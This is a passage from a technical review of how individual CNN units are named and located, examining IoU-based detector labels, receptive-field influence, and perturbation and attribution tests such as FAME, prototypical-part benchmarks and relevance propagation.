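In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a revised method to a VGG-16 trained on 365 scene types. They raised the share of highlighted positions to 1% and scored every unit against 1,825 concepts. In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units, they found matches for 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, although the training data had no airplane label.

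That score could be close to the maximum. Five of the 365 scene types involve aviation, and the test set has 100 images of each type. If airplanes filled a tenth of the pixels in the aviation images and appeared nowhere else, they would cover 0.14% of all pixels, and no unit that highlights 1% of all pixels could score above 14%. A unit that scored 9.0% would cover 69% of the airplane pixels, and 91% of the pixels it highlighted would lie elsewhere. The 10% is an assumption, but the example shows that a unit can highlight most of an object's area and still have a low IoU.

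The reference outlines in this experiment came from a segmentation network trained on labelled scenes, not directly from people. The network's mean IoU for objects is 23.4%, so some disagreements between a unit and the reference may be mistakes in the reference. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be with human outlines, because two networks trained on photographs may rely on the same misleading context.

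As a separate check, Bau, Zhu and colleagues used the unit's highest activation in each image to separate airliners and warplanes from the other ImageNet classes. A simple threshold gave 85.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on everything else. This is strong for a unit trained without airplane labels, but it doesn't make the unit a reliable airplane detector. If the accuracy is 85.6% on both groups and the two airplane classes are among 1,000 equally common classes, only about 1 in 85 images above the threshold belongs to an airplane class.

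### Do these units deserve to be called detectors?

This gap between a unit that responds more to an object and one that reliably signals it is central to Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They first examined precision, the measure used with the human workers in 2014. One unit in a fully connected layer of AlexNet had 59 Monarch butterflies among its 60 strongest images. However, the test set contained 1,241 Monarch images, so those 59 were only 5% of them, and 72 others didn't activate the unit at all. (A fully connected unit has no map and so no segment, but the argument applies equally to convolutional units.)

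They then tested 49 units that Network Dissection had classified as bus detectors. They used 100,000 ImageNet images, 300 of which were labelled as one of three kinds of bus, and counted the buses among each unit's 100 strongest images. These are some of the results:

| Network | Training images | Unit | IoU with "bus" | Buses in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Scenes | 20 | 0.15 | 53 |
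| VGG-16 | Scenes | 191 | 0.15 | 45 |
| VGG-16 | Scenes | 131 | 0.04 | 8 |
| GoogLeNet | Scenes | 824 | 0.17 | 27 |
| GoogLeNet | Scenes | 194 | 0.11 | 2 |
| GoogLeNet | Objects | 582 | 0.08 | 58 |
| GoogLeNet | Objects | 494 | 0.11 | 0 |

No unit had more than 58 buses in its top 100, so none reached the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required in 2014. IoU was also a poor guide to this count. The unit with the highest IoU had 27 buses in its top 100, while one with less than half that IoU had 58.

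Still, the units do respond selectively to buses. Random selection would put 0.3 buses in the top 100, so even the unit with 8 does about 27 times better than chance. Unit 191 of VGG-16 had a mean activation of 131.9 for buses and 16.1 for other images. The test also relies on ImageNet's single label per photograph rather than on pixels, so a response to a bus in a street scene labelled as something else would count as an error. The two measures also use different photographs and different parts of the unit's output. IoU includes all positions above the threshold, whereas the top 100 depends only on the most extreme responses.

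Gale and colleagues concede that the selectivity a unit needs to count as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that a reasonable standard might be that, at some threshold, the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. This is hard to meet for rare objects. The AlexNet test had 581 images for every image of a Monarch butterfly, so a unit that responded to only 1% of the others would still produce almost six false alarms per butterfly. A unit that fails this standard can still provide useful evidence to later layers, which combine it with evidence from many other units. But a reader who sees "bus detector" under a row of highlighted buses will probably expect the unit to meet the standard.

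Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, criticizes the 0.04 cutoff as surprisingly low and says that Bau and colleagues don't explain it. He adds that even their best examples reach an IoU of only 30%, that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, and that a single ResNet has up to 37 units for "airplane".

Bau and colleagues had defended the cutoff in their 2017 paper by saying that a different value changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This justifies using the cutoff to compare networks, but readers use the figures to call a particular unit with an IoU of 0.05 a bus detector. The defence doesn't justify that, so Freiesleben's criticism stands on this point.

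His objection to the 30% score is weaker. If the unit's and the concept's regions are equally large, a score of 30% means that each shares 46% of its area with the other, whereas he takes it to mean that they match only to 30%. The fixed threshold also keeps many scores low. In the journal version, the best bus and airplane units of two networks score above 0.25. Segments covering 0.5% of the pixels can score that high only for concepts that cover between 0.125% and 2% of them.

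Freiesleben also argues that a unit represents a concept only if removing it impairs what the network does with that concept. He cites a 2018 experiment in which removing units lowered the accuracy for individual classes by about 8% on average. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed more units and found a larger effect. For each type of scene, they set the 20 most important of the 512 units to zero, and accuracy at telling that scene from the others fell to 53.0% on average, where guessing gives 50%. For ski resorts, the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing just those four lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%.

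The result suggests that these units have a function in the network. But Bau and colleagues chose them for their effect on accuracy, so the experiment doesn't test whether their names are right. A "snow" unit that actually responds to any bright, smooth surface could be just as important for recognising ski resorts.

### Location at a finer scale than the field

Overlap scores measure one unit at a time. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) tested whether the activations at a cell, taken together, contain precise information about what is at the cell's centre, using a network almost identical to AlexNet. This information could plausibly be lost because the receptive fields are so large.

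They began with a visual test. They divided a photograph into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and described each patch by the activations of all units at the cell centred on it. They replaced each patch with the most similar ones from a database of at least a million. A cat's eyes were replaced by other eyes in the right position, and its fur by other fur. If a cell had mixed together everything in its receptive field, the replacements would have come from the wrong places.

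Next, they aligned pairs of photographs of the same kind of object. For each cell position p in one photograph, they looked for a displacement w(p) to a matching position in the other, minimising

E(w) = Σ_p ‖f_s(p) − f_t(p + w(p))‖ + β Σ_{(p,q)} ‖w(p) − w(q)‖²

Here f_s and f_t are the activations in the two photographs. The first sum penalises poor matches, and the second penalises neighbouring positions p and q that move differently. To check the alignment, they transferred *keypoints*, such as an eye or a wheel that people had marked, from one photograph to the other. They compared conv4 with SIFT, a hand-designed description of small image patches, and with simply copying the keypoints without alignment. A keypoint counts as correct if its error is below a given fraction of the longer side of the object's bounding box:

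| Allowed error | conv4 | SIFT | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.9% | 24.7% | 19.9% |
| 5% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| 2.5% | 4.08% | 3.55% | 2.35% |

The network did about as well as SIFT, and slightly better when the tolerance was strict. The alignment was still poor, since three quarters of the keypoints were wrong even at the loosest tolerance. But the network was trained only to classify whole images, whereas SIFT was designed for local matching.

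In two further tests, Long and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations. Given a keypoint's position, the classifier identified the keypoint correctly 56% of the time with conv4 and 51% with the best version of SIFT. The gap was larger when the classifier had to find the keypoints itself. For this test, they enlarged each object to 500 × 500 pixels and used blocks of 3 × 3 conv5 cells, with a combined receptive field 195 pixels wide. With some help from the keypoint positions in a similar training image, the conv5 classifier placed 42.5% of the keypoints within 50 pixels of their marked positions, compared with 28.4% for SIFT.

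For some keypoints, the peak of the classifier's response was more precise than the 16-pixel spacing of the cells. This required running the classifier at single-pixel steps around the keypoint, which gives more measurements than one activation map. Long and colleagues also noticed small offsets in the predicted eyes and noses, which they attribute to the coarse grid.

These results fit the finding that pixels near the centre of a field have the most influence on average, and they make it reasonable to place an activation there. But the classifiers used all 256 or 384 units at a cell and learned from marked keypoints how to combine them. A single unit could be much less precise than the whole set, and its segment could still lie beside the object.

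### Do wider effective fields produce better maps?

Class activation maps also combine many units, and they tend to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a bird's head. Networks with very large kernels do better, and a common explanation is that their wide effective receptive fields can cover the whole object. *CAM Back Again* (Yasuki and Taki, 2024) tested this explanation on photographs of 200 bird species. The networks were trained only on species labels, and the score was the percentage of photographs in which a box around the highlighted region matched the box a person had drawn.

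A published result for a ResNet with ordinary class activation maps was 73.2%. RepLKNet, with kernels up to 31 cells wide, reached 90.99%, but kernel size alone doesn't explain the improvement. Yasuki and Taki also examined ConvNeXt, whose kernels are 7 cells wide, and SLaK, whose kernels are up to 51 wide. When they built the maps only from units with positive weights, RepLKNet scored 79%, while SLaK scored 66.6%, no better than ConvNeXt's 67.3%.

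Yasuki and Taki attribute the differences to the activation maps. They calculated the first principal component, the single pattern that best summarises the maps of all units. In RepLKNet, this pattern followed the bird closely, while in ConvNeXt it spread somewhat beyond it. In SLaK, it was often confined to a small area or fell on the background. Using the pattern directly as a map gave 93.6% for RepLKNet, 83.3% for ConvNeXt and 30.5% for SLaK, although they didn't choose the threshold for the RepLKNet result on a separate set of images. They conclude that the size of the effective field is hard to defend as the main cause of better localisation. Because the three families of networks differ in many ways, the comparison can't rule out some contribution from field size, but it refutes the simple rule that a wider field gives better localisation.

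In ConvNeXt and RepLKNet, the first component explained more than half of the variation in the maps, so many units highlight much the same region. If dozens of units all cover the whole bird, their segments agree well with the box a person drew but don't show how the units differ.

Newer work still finds ordinary class activation maps incomplete. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) reports a mean IoU of 46.5% between these maps and the objects in the Pascal VOC training images, and 60.1% for its own method. The method adds up positive gradients from several layers and averages them over regions found by grouping similar features from the network's early layers. As with the learned upsamplers, the better outline comes partly from edges in the photograph.

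Cai and Abhayaratne point out that methods designed to explain a classifier may highlight the background, because they aim to show whatever contributed to the output. This is an error if the goal is to outline objects, but it may be the most important result if the goal is to find out what a network responds to. If a boat classifier relies on water, a faithful map should include the water, which will lower its IoU with "boat".

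The same problem affects the scores of single units. An IoU is calculated from a unit's activations and a set of labels, without changing any pixels to see whether the activation changes. Suppose two units produce identical maps, with high values at cells centred on buses, but one responds to the bus and the other to the road beneath it. This is possible in a late layer, where the receptive field of a cell centred on the bus can easily include the road. Both units would get the same IoU and the name "bus".

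## Does the segment contain the pixels the unit responds to?

To tell a bus unit from a road unit, one has to change pixels and see which changes affect the activation. Making a segment involves no such test. It relies on an inference instead:

1. The unit's activation is high at a certain cell.
2. The cell's receptive field is centred on a known pixel.
3. Pixels near this centre have the most influence on the cell.
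4. Therefore, the thing that the unit detects lies near this pixel.

### How much influence comes from under the highlight?

The unit's high activation is measured, so there is little doubt about it. The kernel sizes, strides and paddings determine the centre of the theoretical receptive field. If the weights are uneven, the pixels that most influence the unit may lie away from that centre.

The claim about influence near the centre holds on average for AlexNet and the ordinary ResNets, but "near" can mean a long way. Take a cell in the middle of the photograph, and suppose that its influence follows a bell curve with the σ estimated earlier for each network. The table gives the share of the influence within the photograph that comes from the 32 × 32 pixels around the cell's centre, and from a square that covers a tenth of the photograph:

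| Network | σ in pixels | Share from 32 × 32 pixels | Share from 71 × 71 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, pool5 | 30 | 16% | 58% |
| ResNet-50, last layer | 64 | 5% | 21% |
| ResNet-34, last layer | 96 | 3% | 15% |

When the threshold is set at half the cell's value, a single active cell produces a segment no larger than about 32 × 32 pixels. In ResNet-50, about 95% of the average influence on that cell comes from outside this area, so the segment can't be assumed to contain most of the evidence. It is still the best guess, because no other square of the same size has more influence on average.

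Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that shows how far the fields extend. They took a variant of VGG-16 whose last maps have 14 × 14 cells and cut the connections from the lower nine rows of cells to the classifier. If each row depended only on the strip of the photograph beneath it, the classifier would no longer see the lower 64% of the photograph. It actually loses only the lowest 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24%, because the fields of the five remaining rows extend that far down. (The class-level maps they tested highlighted parts of even this invisible strip.)

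The conclusion that the detected thing lies near the centre also applies an average to a single case. The bell curves are averages over photographs and, in the ResNets, over units. In one photograph, a single unit may respond to a small region, which would make a small segment reasonable, but that region may lie well away from the cell's centre.

### What if the map were transposed?

Carmichael and colleagues doubt that a cell's position reliably indicates anything about the image. Stretching a map to the size of the image uses only the two sizes, so it matches cells to pixels in the same way whatever the layers in between do. They point out that transposing a hidden map, which swaps its rows and columns, would destroy the match between cells and pixels.

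Suppose we transpose every map in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet. The network then averages each map over all positions, so moving the values around doesn't change the average, and every photograph gets the same class with the same confidence as before. But a lamp in the top right corner of a photograph now produces a high value in the bottom left corner of the map, so the enlarged map highlights whatever is in the bottom left of the photograph. We couldn't detect this mistake from the network's accuracy or outputs.

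If the receptive fields are small, tracing them exactly exposes the transposition, because the bottom left cell then has a field in the top right of the photograph. Tracing can't expose it if every field covers the whole photograph, because the fields are then the same with or without the transposition. Carmichael and colleagues report that the average field covers 100% of the image in most of the networks used for earlier prototypical-part models. The lowest figure is about 70%, for VGG-19. They ask whether it is fair to draw a box around 5% of a photograph and present it as the source of a decision when the value depends on every pixel.

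Ordinary CNNs contain no transpositions, however, and convolutions cannot easily learn one. A filter's weights are the same everywhere, so activations move in the same direction as the things that cause them. If the effective stride is 32, moving the whole photograph 32 pixels to the right moves the activation map one cell to the right, at least where the border has no effect. In a transposed map, the activations would move down instead.

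The shared weights still allow a constant offset, because a 3 × 3 kernel with all its weight at one edge shifts the entire map by one position. In the version of ResNet-50 that has a 427-pixel field, the three 3 × 3 kernels of the last stage could together shift a feature by 16 + 32 + 32 = 80 pixels. A lamp unit with this offset would always highlight the wall beside the lamp. Large offsets are probably uncommon, since the activations in Long and colleagues' experiments matched what was at each cell's centre well, but those experiments didn't test single units or deeper networks.

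Training could also produce a network whose late layers ignore position. Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, which contains 32×32-pixel images in 100 categories. They shuffled the cells of each map into a new random order, separately for each map, before each of the last 30% of the convolutional layers. The network reached an accuracy of 74.07%, compared with 74.10% for the same network without shuffling, even though enlarging one of its late maps would put the highlight in a random place.

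When Fan and colleagues trained the network normally and shuffled the maps only during testing, accuracy fell to 23.49%. Ordinary training therefore produces late layers that rely on the arrangement of the cells, even though the task doesn't require it. The experiment understates how much position matters, because in a standard VGG-16 a 32-pixel image leaves only 2 × 2 cells in the last three convolutional layers. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, shuffling just the last 6% of ResNet-50 lowered accuracy from 75.47% to 74.68%. In a network that both locates and names objects, shuffling one late layer raised the share of predictions with a badly placed box from 14.2% to 28.4%.

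Carmichael and colleagues are right that accurate classification doesn't guarantee a match between cells and pixels. Convolution makes the match likely, and training usually preserves it, but how closely it holds in a given layer has to be measured.

### Depth, shortcuts and borders

The segment tends to match the pixels a unit responds to less closely in deeper layers. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) reports that scrambling the positions in a feature map reduces classification accuracy less in higher layers. The trained filters may be one reason. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) notes that a filter with nearly equal weights acts as a pooling layer, since it adds up a feature's values over its whole window, and reports that such pooling emerges during training. A 3 × 3 filter of this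 kind gives nearly the same output whichever of the nine positions contains the feature. After several such layers, a high value shows only that the feature is somewhere in a large neighbourhood.

Shortcuts around the blocks of a ResNet help to preserve position, because a path that mostly follows them passes through few kernels and stays close to the cell's centre. But the kernels inside a block can bring in a feature from a neighbouring position, which the network adds to whatever the shortcut carries. A cell can therefore combine evidence from two separate places, although a segment marks only one. In networks that are not aligned, the paths also have different centres.

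Padding creates a different problem at the borders. In ResNet-50 with symmetric padding, the corner cell's field is centred on pixel 0, so half of the bell curve along each axis lies outside the photograph. With a σ of 64 pixels, the remaining influence is centred about 51 pixels from each of the two edges. Paths that enter the padding in any layer also end there, which moves this centre further inwards. The highlight therefore appears in the corner, but the pixels that caused it are more likely to be closer to the middle.

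The padding also weakens the argument from shared weights, because a filter can respond differently near the zeros at the border. In the last layer of ResNet-50, every receptive field extends beyond the photograph, so the network could in principle learn a different relation between cell and image at each position.

### FAME: which pixels would silence a cell?

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested the match by tracing the cells of the last 7 × 7 map back to pixels. FAME stands for Feature Activation Map Explanation. It grew out of a method for constructing adversarial images, which are images altered to mislead a network. For a cell k, the procedure is as follows:

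1. Add up the absolute activations of all units at the cell. This sum, ‖a[k]‖₁, is the quantity to reduce, and the target is zero.
2. Compute its gradient with respect to every pixel of the photograph, and divide the gradient by its largest absolute value.
3. Subtract 1/255 of the result from the photograph. The most sensitive pixel value thus changes by one grey level, and the others change in proportion to their gradients.
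4. Repeat the last two steps 500 times.
5. Take the absolute difference between the altered photograph and the original, convert it to grey, blur it with a σ of 7.7 pixels and divide by its maximum.

The resulting map is bright where the photograph had to change most to remove the cell's activations. The method recomputes the gradient after every small change, so it can find pixels that influence the activations only after other pixels have changed. A single gradient misses these pixels, as in the example of the unit that outputs the larger of two values.

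Zhang and Günther applied this to a photograph of a bear and a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Some cells depended mostly on a small part of the animal, such as its head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. The regions differed in size between cells, although all cells in a layer have theoretical receptive fields of the same size.

In a second test, Zhang and Günther used face-recognition networks and traced the top row of cells on a face in profile. In the shallowest network, IResNet34, each cell corresponded to a fairly fixed local area. In the deeper IResNet50 and IResNet101, the regions were larger and had shifted, so that the top-row cells drew on the central part of the face instead of the area beneath them. They conclude that enlarging the maps of such networks is unreliable.

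If this holds generally, a highlight on the forehead could stand for evidence from the nose. The shift fits what one would expect at a border, where the upper half of each cell's receptive field is cut off. The networks' design may also contribute, because face-recognition networks of this kind give each position in the last map its own weights in the next layer. The top row often contains little besides hair and background, so training may have filled its cells with more useful information from below. This second explanation would not apply to an ordinary classifier, which averages over positions.

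The evidence is thin for such a broad conclusion. Zhang and Günther judged the shift by eye, on a single profile face, and didn't measure how far the regions moved. Their description of the experiments also lists IResNet18 as the small network, while the figure names IResNet34. The comparison of shallow and deep networks holds either way, but it is unclear at how many layers the shift begins.

The method may also make the regions look wider than they are. Zhang and Günther used 500 repetitions, but when they varied the number for explanations of a network's final output, the maps settled after roughly 75 to 200, and more than 300 mainly added background. Each map is scaled to its own maximum, so a region's brightness doesn't show how strongly the cell depends on it. Because FAME lowers all units at a cell together, a lamp unit could have a small, well-placed region even if the combined region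 is large and shifted.

### Changing only what lies outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured the influence of pixels outside a segment directly. They studied networks with *prototypical parts*. Such a network stores learned vectors, each meant to represent an object part like a bird's beak. It compares each vector p with the vector z of all activations at every cell. In ProtoPNet, the original design from 2019, the similarity is

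sim(p, z) = log((‖z − p‖ + 1)/(‖z − p‖ + η))

where η is a very small number. The similarities at all cells form a similarity map, which plays the same role as a unit's activation map. The network uses the highest value, g, to classify the photograph. A user sees the photograph with a box around the highest part of the enlarged map, next to the training image that the prototype came from.

The benchmark tests whether g depends only on the pixels in the box. It uses the test photographs of CUB-200-2011, a collection of 200 bird species. For each photograph x:

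1. Find the prototype with the highest g.
2. Enlarge its similarity map with bilinear interpolation and find the 10% of pixels with the highest values. Draw the smallest box b(x) that contains them all.
3. Follow the gradient to change the pixels outside the box so that g falls as much as possible. Each of the 40 steps changes the pixels by at most 0.01, with a total limit of 0.4.
4. Run the altered photograph x̄ through the network and draw a new box b(x̄).

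Sacha and colleagues then compute three measures, averaged over all photographs. The *location change* is one minus the IoU of the two boxes:

PLC = 1 − |b(x) ∩ b(x̄)| / |b(x) ∪ b(x̄)|

The *activation change* is the relative drop in the highest similarity:

PAC = (g(x) − g(x̄)) / g(x)

The *rank change* (PRC) counts how many more prototypes of other classes have a higher activation than the chosen prototype after the alteration than before. They also compare the network's accuracy before and after the alteration.

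These are the results for four designs, all with a ResNet-34 as the underlying CNN and averaged over three training runs:

| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |

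The activation change is the clearest evidence. It would be 0% if the cell with the highest similarity depended only on pixels inside the box, because changing pixels outside the box could not lower that similarity. It is above 0% in all four models, so in each model the boxes miss some of what the prototypes respond to. In ProtoPNet, changes outside the box remove nearly a quarter of the activation on average.

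These values are harder to use for ranking the models, because each model computes similarity differently. Suppose the squared distance d between a cell's vector and a prototype doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. ProtoPNet's similarity, a logarithmic function of d, falls by 25%, while ProtoTree's, e^(−d), falls by only 10%. The same disturbance at the cell therefore looks much larger in ProtoPNet. Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet's low values come mainly from its similarity function, since removing its special training terms made little difference.

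The rank change has a similar problem. ProtoPNet normally has 2,000 prototypes for these birds, and ProtoTree about 200. If Sacha and colleagues kept these numbers, falling 13 places is minor in ProtoPNet but substantial in ProtoTree. That would fit ProtoTree's 12-point drop in accuracy, the largest of the four.

A location change is weaker evidence of outside influence than an activation change, because the box depends on the whole map. Changing pixels outside the box affects the cells outside it, and if some of these rise into the top 10%, the box grows or moves even if the strongest cell keeps its value. An average location change of 24% could mean that a 71-pixel square moved only about 10 pixels sideways in each photograph, or that it stayed put in three quarters of them and moved to an entirely new place in the rest.

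Sacha and colleagues repeated the test with a VGG-16 in place of the ResNet-34. The activation change fell to 7.0% for ProtoPNet and 1.0% for TesNet, and the rank change fell to about one place for both. They attribute these smaller changes to VGG's narrower receptive field. The comparison supports the idea that wide receptive fields make segments less trustworthy, but the two networks also differ in other ways. TesNet's accuracy, however, dropped slightly more with VGG-16 (6.7 points) than with ResNet-34 (5.8 points).

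### Would ordinary changes matter as much?

The alterations in this benchmark are tuned to the network's gradients, and no real photograph contains such a pattern. Tuning matters a lot when there are many pixels. About 45,000 pixels lie outside a box that covers a tenth of a 224×224-pixel photograph. If each can raise or lower an activation by 0.001, changing them all in the direction that lowers it can reduce the activation by 45. When each pixel changes in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and the activation typically shifts by only about 0.2. A large activation change in the benchmark may therefore add up thousands of tiny effects that never line up in practice. The same objection applies to FAME, which also follows the gradient.

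The objection limits what the benchmark proves, but the segment is still not a complete account of the evidence. The tuned changes show that pixels outside the box can affect the prototype, though not how often they do so in ordinary photographs. The benchmark can also understate the effect of outside pixels, because its changes are small. Replacing a lake with a meadow changes pixels by far more, and in a pattern that the network has learned to recognise. TesNet's 3.4% is therefore reassuring about small disturbances, but it sets no limit on the effect of a new background.

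Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, used a test without tuned changes. They coloured the most highlighted pixels of a photograph black, up to 2% of its area, and recorded how much of the prototype's similarity remained at the original cell. If the highlight marks the right pixels, little should remain. They compared the enlarged similarity map with a random choice of pixels and with a map that traces relevance back through the network. With ResNet-50 as the underlying CNN, the average share of the similarity that remained in test photographs was:

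| Model and photographs | Enlarged map | Relevance-based map | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

In ProtoTree, blacking out the highlighted pixels had barely more effect than blacking out random ones. Blacking out equally small sets of pixels chosen with the relevance-based map had a much larger effect, so the highlight was mostly in the wrong place. ProtoPNet's highlights on birds were considerably better, but Xu-Darme and colleagues had cropped those photographs to the bird, which they point out makes the important pixels harder to miss.

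The misplaced highlights also misrepresent what the network relies on. In ProtoTree, 51.9% of the highlighted patches in test photographs lay on the background, with less than 5% of their area on the bird. A reader would conclude that the network often recognises birds by branches or sky. With the relevance-based map, only 0.5% of the patches were on the background. In one example, the highlight marked tree branches, but the similarity also depended on the bird next to them.

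Black pixels are artificial too, but the comparison with randomly chosen pixels partly controls for this, since those are also blacked out. The test therefore supports the claim that an enlarged map can miss the important pixels even without adversarial tuning, at least in these networks.

Carmichael and colleagues ran the opposite test. They started with an image of random pixels, restored the photograph's pixels one by one, beginning with the most highlighted, and measured how many it took for the prototype's similarity to return to its original value. In a model based on the last pooling layer of VGG-16, it took 55.5% of the pixels with the enlarged map, but 32.0% when they mapped each similarity onto the cell's exact receptive field. In a model based on an earlier stage of ResNet-50, it took 97.8% and 72.8%.

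Full recovery is a strict criterion, since the last few percent of a similarity may depend on scattered pixels. Carmichael and colleagues also averaged the similarity over the whole process, on a scale where 1 is the original value. The VGG-16 model averaged 0.82 with the enlarged map and 0.90 with exact fields. The enlarged map found many important pixels early, but a box around its top 5% would have left out much of what the prototype's similarity depended on.

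### A boat unit that needs water

These tests treat everything outside the highlight alike. For naming a unit, it matters what the outside pixels contribute. Consider a unit that responds to a boat only if water surrounds it. For the cell centred on the boat, let b be the share of the hull that is visible and w the share of the surroundings that is water, both between 0 and 1, and let the activation be

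y = 10 · ReLU(b + w − 1)

The unit's activation is 10 for a boat on a lake but 0 for an empty lake or a boat on a trailer, so activation requires both the boat and the water.

Suppose that in a photograph of the lake, the cell on the boat has the value 10, its neighbours have the value 0, the threshold is 5 and the cells are 32 pixels apart. Anchored interpolation then produces a segment that extends 16 pixels from the centre of the boat in each direction. If the hull is large enough, the segment lies entirely on it, so it correctly shows where the boat is but includes no water. Most people who saw a row of such photographs would call the unit a boat detector, and an overlap score would provide little evidence against that label if nearly all photographs of boats also show water.

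Measuring each pixel's influence may not reveal the water either. Suppose the hull covers 1,000 pixels and the surrounding water 9,000. A small change in b or w has the same effect on y, but w is spread over nine times as many pixels, so each hull pixel has nine times the gradient of a water pixel. A map that keeps everything above half the maximum then shows only the hull. Covering small patches gives a similar result. Hiding 500 hull pixels lowers the activation from 10 to 5, while hiding 500 water pixels lowers it to about 9.4. The activation drops to 0 if all the water is covered at once.

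The benchmark of Sacha and colleagues could detect this dependence, since it changes everything outside the box together. But a researcher couldn't tell from the resulting number whether the unit needs water or has many weak and meaningless connections to the background. To find out, the researcher could keep the boat's pixels fixed, replace the water with grass, sand or a road, and record the activation of the same cell. If the activation stays at 10 on every background, the name "boat" is justified as far as the surroundings are concerned. If it falls to 0 on all of them, the unit detects boats on water. The segment on the original photograph is the same in both cases.

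## Do attribution maps computed for each image locate a unit's evidence better?

A receptive field is the same for every photograph, so it can't show that a lamp unit responded to the shade in one bedroom and to the edge of the table in another. Researchers therefore also compute a separate *attribution map* for each photograph. The map gives each pixel a value for its contribution to one chosen number, called the target.

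The target is usually a class score, such as the network's score for "bedroom". To study a unit, one can choose the value of a single cell instead, or combine all the cells in the unit's activation map. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, starts from half the sum of the map's squared activations. The gradient of this target is

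Σ_q h_q · ∂h_q/∂x

where h_q is the value of cell q. Each cell's gradient counts in proportion to the cell's value, so two lamps can both appear in the map and inactive cells add nothing.

### Sending a signal back to the pixels

The simplest attribution map is the gradient. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it as brightest where a small change to a pixel would change the class score most. It needs the same backward pass as an effective receptive field but no averaging over photographs, so it can reveal a distant pixel that matters in only one photograph out of a hundred. But like effective fields, gradient maps describe only the effects of small changes and can contain periodic patterns caused by strides.

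Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), used a different backward pass, known as deconvolution. They kept one activation, set all others in its layer to zero and sent the value back through the same filters in reverse. Guided backpropagation combines their rule with the ordinary gradient. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) describes it as a change to the ReLU step that strengthens the gradient flow. The three methods differ in which signals they let through a ReLU:

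| Input to the ReLU | Signal coming back | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation remove negative signals at every ReLU, so their maps can miss parts of the image that suppress the unit. The maps look cleaner than raw gradients and often show recognisable outlines, but these may come from the photograph rather than from anything the unit has learned.

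### Dividing the activation among the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the target's value as a quantity to share out. If input i contributes z_ij to the total z_j at position j, it receives the same fraction of that position's relevance:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

For example, if a cell has the value 8 and receives 6 from one input and 2 from another, those inputs get relevances of 6 and 2. Repeating this step down to the image divides the 8 among the pixels.

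*This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) introduced Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which adapts LRP to prototypical parts. PRP assigns all of the prototype's highest similarity to the cell where it occurred. It then divides that value among the cell's 128 units, giving more to units whose activations match the prototype closely. From there, LRP continues to the pixels, using a rule for the convolutional layers that counts only positive contributions.

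Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) starts from a class score instead. It passes relevance from that score back to the unit's layer, sets the relevance of that layer's other units to zero, and passes the rest back to the pixels (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022, *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*). The resulting map shows which pixels contributed to the class score through that unit.

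Relevance maps show how the network uses a unit's response, which is different from what activated the unit. In a VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues found four units that respond to buttons and keys and have partly similar activation maps. For a photograph of a remote control, the activation maps show that all four units respond to the buttons, but the two units for round buttons had mostly positive relevance, the unit for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. For laptops, the pattern was nearly reversed.

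For a unit with only one active cell, the class can't change the shape of the CRP map. Below the unit, the LRP rule divides the cell's relevance in the same proportions whatever its size or sign, so choosing another class only changes the map's strength or sign. With several active cells, the class also determines how much each cell contributes to the map. Achtibat and colleagues examined one unit that has high relevance for watermarks in photographs of safes and whistles, for whiskers in photographs of pumas and for the threads of spiderwebs.

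Other attribution methods can also trace a class score to the pixels through a hidden layer. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) first divides the score among groups of activations, then divides each group's share among the pixels. For a basketball photograph, this gave separate maps for the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) multiplies the gradient of the class score with respect to each cell by the gradient of that cell with respect to the pixels, then sums the products over the chosen units.

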